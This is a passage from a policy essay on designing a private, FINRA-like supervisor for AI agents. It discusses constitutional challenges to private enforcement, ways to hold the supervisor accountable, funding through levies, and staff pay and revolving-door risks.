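- In 2025 it let a private company help calculate telephone companies' contributions to a public fund, because the figures had no effect without a federal agency's approval.

Enforcement is harder to fit into this pattern than rule-making, because a penalty can do damage before any official reviews it. Alpine Securities, a broker, has fought FINRA in court since 2022 over this and other issues. FINRA ordered Alpine to stop charging certain fees, then tried to expel it through a fast procedure after finding more than 35,000 violations of the order. In November 2024 a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably could not expel Alpine before the SEC had reviewed the case. According to AltsWire's *Court Dismisses Alpine's Constitutional Challenge to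 FINRA Authority*, FINRA then changed its rules to require that review. Judge Howell later ruled for FINRA on seven of Alpine's eight claims and found that she had no jurisdiction over the eighth. Alpine said it would appeal.

Appeals courts disagree about a similar private body that polices horse racing under FTC oversight. The Fifth Circuit struck down the body's enforcement powers in 2026 because the body could investigate and fine people without the FTC's permission, and its penalties normally took effect at once. The Sixth Circuit upheld the powers, partly because the FTC could write rules to control the body more closely. Both sides' requests for Supreme Court review were still pending on 8 September.

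The Fifth Circuit's reasoning would threaten a private AI body's power to act in an emergency. If the body's staff paused a payment tool at 3 am, the order would take effect before any official had seen it. Congress could require the supervising agency to approve the triggers for a pause in advance, or to keep an official on duty to confirm each order. No court appears to have ruled on either arrangement for AI.

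Adding government control creates a different problem. In 1995 the Supreme Court treated the railway company Amtrak as part of the government because Congress had created it to serve public goals and the government had permanent power to appoint most of its directors. If an AI body met the same test, *Slaughter* might apply to its board, and the body could lose the protection that Thomas wants.

Some lawyers think calling the body private should not exempt it from constitutional requirements. Morgan (2026), in *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI*, argues that FINRA already violates the Constitution because the people who enforce federal law there have not been properly appointed. The Cato Institute's *Private Entities That Wield Public Power Aren't Exempt from the Appointments Clause* makes the same case against the horse-racing body's directors. The organisations behind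 both pieces have filed briefs for that position, but at least one judge, Justin Walker, has shared some of their concern. He wrote in 2023 that FINRA's hearing officers were probably unlawfully insulated from the president, according to Quinn Emanuel's *FINRA Under Fire*.

Frazier (2026) argues in *Congress Cannot Copy and Paste FINRA into AI* that closer government supervision would make a private body easier to defend in court, but would bring back the approvals and delays it was supposed to avoid. He would let private bodies write standards, test models and carry out audits. A federal agency would impose fines, compulsory disclosure and suspensions itself, or promptly review them before they took effect. On those terms, a private board would be a well-protected source of expert advice, but officials whom the president can dismiss would hold the emergency powers.

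### Holding the supervisor to account

An independent supervisor can still be wrong, slow or too friendly with the industry, so somebody has to check its work. The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) answers mainly to the European Parliament. Its chair attends a public hearing in Parliament at least once a year, when the ESRB publishes its annual report, and more often if there is widespread financial distress. At least twice a year, the chair also talks in private with the leaders of Parliament's economic committee. Parliament can ask the ESRB to examine a particular issue, but it cannot dismiss the chair.

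In similar private meetings, legislators could ask an agent supervisor why it had not acted on a flaw that was still secret.

Courts provide a less balanced check. A platform can sue over an order that costs it money, but a patient who went without medicine usually cannot sue over the supervisor's failure to give an order. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the US Supreme Court held that courts should not normally review an agency's decision not to enforce the law. The threat of lawsuits therefore gives officials another reason to wait. Review can also come too late to help the company. FINRA fined the broker Frank Black nearly $250,000 and barred him for life, and the SEC took 11 years to reduce the fine to $73,500 and lift the ban, according to his lawyers at the Pacific Legal Foundation (*Court agrees FINRA is unconstitutional but dismisses case on timing*).

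Auditors can directly examine a supervisor's failure to act. When a US bank failure causes a large loss to the deposit insurance fund, the inspector general of the bank's regulator must investigate why it happened and how well the regulator had supervised the bank. After every severe disruption, an outside auditor could similarly establish when the agent supervisor first had evidence of the fault and what it did next.

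Publishing votes would help hold board members accountable before anything goes wrong. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee must publish a record of each meeting within six weeks. An agent supervisor could also publish each member's vote whenever the board rejected a measure that staff had recommended, delaying publication if the measure concerned a secret flaw. Members who voted to wait could then be blamed if they were wrong.

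### Who should pay

| Source of money | Advantage | Danger |
|---|---|---|
| Annual vote by legislators | Elected representatives control the budget | They may cut it after a few quiet years |
| Levy on AI companies | Firms that create the risk pay for its supervision | A few large payers may expect favours |
| Levy on computing power | Spreads the cost across all AI users, including users of foreign models on domestic servers | Also charges for computing that runs no agents |

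The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) uses the second model. The largest online platforms and search engines pay an annual fee, capped at 0.05% of each company's worldwide net income, to cover the European Commission's costs of supervising them. Meta and TikTok challenged their first bills, and the EU's General Court annulled them in September 2025. The court ruled that the Commission should have set its method for counting users, which affects each company's share, in a separate legal act that Parliament and member states could have blocked, not in each company's fee decision. It let the fees stand for up to 12 months while the Commission corrected the procedure.

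Legislators can avoid that dispute by writing the formula into the law. They should also avoid basing the fee on profit. Meta complained that under the DSA, companies that record a loss pay nothing, however much supervision they need, and the others have to pay more as a result. Many AI companies spend heavily and could report losses for years, so a fee based on revenue would be more reliable.

Such a fee would be tiny relative to the companies' revenue. In September 2026 Axios, citing unnamed sources, put OpenAI's recurring revenue at nearly $70 billion a year. A source told Reuters that Anthropic's had passed $65 billion by the end of July. A $100 million budget would be 0.074% of the combined $135 billion. If the companies paid in proportion to revenue, OpenAI would owe about $52 million and Anthropic about $48 million. Both revenue figures are unaudited, come from different dates and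 project recent sales over a full year. If actual revenue were half as high, the fee would be 0.15% of it.

The companies can afford to pay, but if only two pay, each would provide about half of the supervisor's income. The law should make payment compulsory and give the companies no say over the budget. Charging agent platforms and large users of agents too would make the supervisor less dependent on each company. It would also match the fees more closely to the sources of risk, since developers do not control how other firms connect their agents.

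Thomas proposes a levy on computing power with a minimum and a maximum rate, but a minimum rate does not guarantee a minimum budget. If customers spend $200 billion a year on computing, a rate of 0.05% raises $100 million. If spending halves in a crash, the same rate raises $50 million, while failing platforms create more work for the supervisor. A reserve equal to one year's budget of $100 million would cover the shortfall for two years.

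### Staff pay and the revolving door

Thomas suggests paying an AI engineer $1 million a year. At that salary, 40 engineers would take up 40% of a $100 million budget. He doubts that Congress would ever let a public agency pay that much, but Congress has made smaller exceptions. About a third of the SEC's staff left between 1998 and 2000, and in 2002 Congress let the agency pay salaries closer to those at the bank regulators, which already had their own pay scales. An agent supervisor with similar freedom to set salaries would still pay far less than AI developers do, so it would probably lose many engineers after a few years.

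A supervisor's staff may be lenient toward a developer they expect to work for next, or they may be stricter to show future employers how well they know the rules. Research supports both possibilities. A 2015 study by Ed deHaan and colleagues found that SEC lawyers who later moved to private law firms had generally pursued stronger cases, with some signs of leniency in particular groups. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found in 2018 that US patent examiners granted more patents to the firms that later hired them.

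Supervisors can be lenient for other reasons too. Sumit Agarwal and colleagues studied US banks that federal and state supervisors examined in turn. Federal supervisors lowered the banks' ratings about twice as often as state supervisors did. The study found no sign that job prospects explained the difference, but linked it to state supervisors' concern for the local economy and, to some extent, their smaller resources. Rotating examiners between companies, or having a second team repeat some examinations, would expose such differences.

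US law requires senior bank examiners to wait one year after leaving the regulator before working for a bank they recently oversaw. A similar rule for AI would need limits, because there are so few leading developers that a ban covering all of them could shut an engineer out of the field. The supervisor could bar engineers only from the companies they had examined and pay them during the waiting period. Nguyen and colleagues would also try to enlarge the pool of evaluators by offering scholarships to students who agree to work in public service and making careers stable enough that people stay.

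Engineers may have conflicts of interest before they join the supervisor. Those who worked for an AI company may own shares in it worth more than many years of public salary, and shares in an unlisted company can be hard to sell. Until they have sold their shares, they should not work on matters involving that company or its close rivals. Thomas would also have the supervisor borrow engineers from AI companies to help draft rules. These engineers would bring current knowledge but later return to employers that have to follow the rules, so the supervisor's permanent staff should write the final text.
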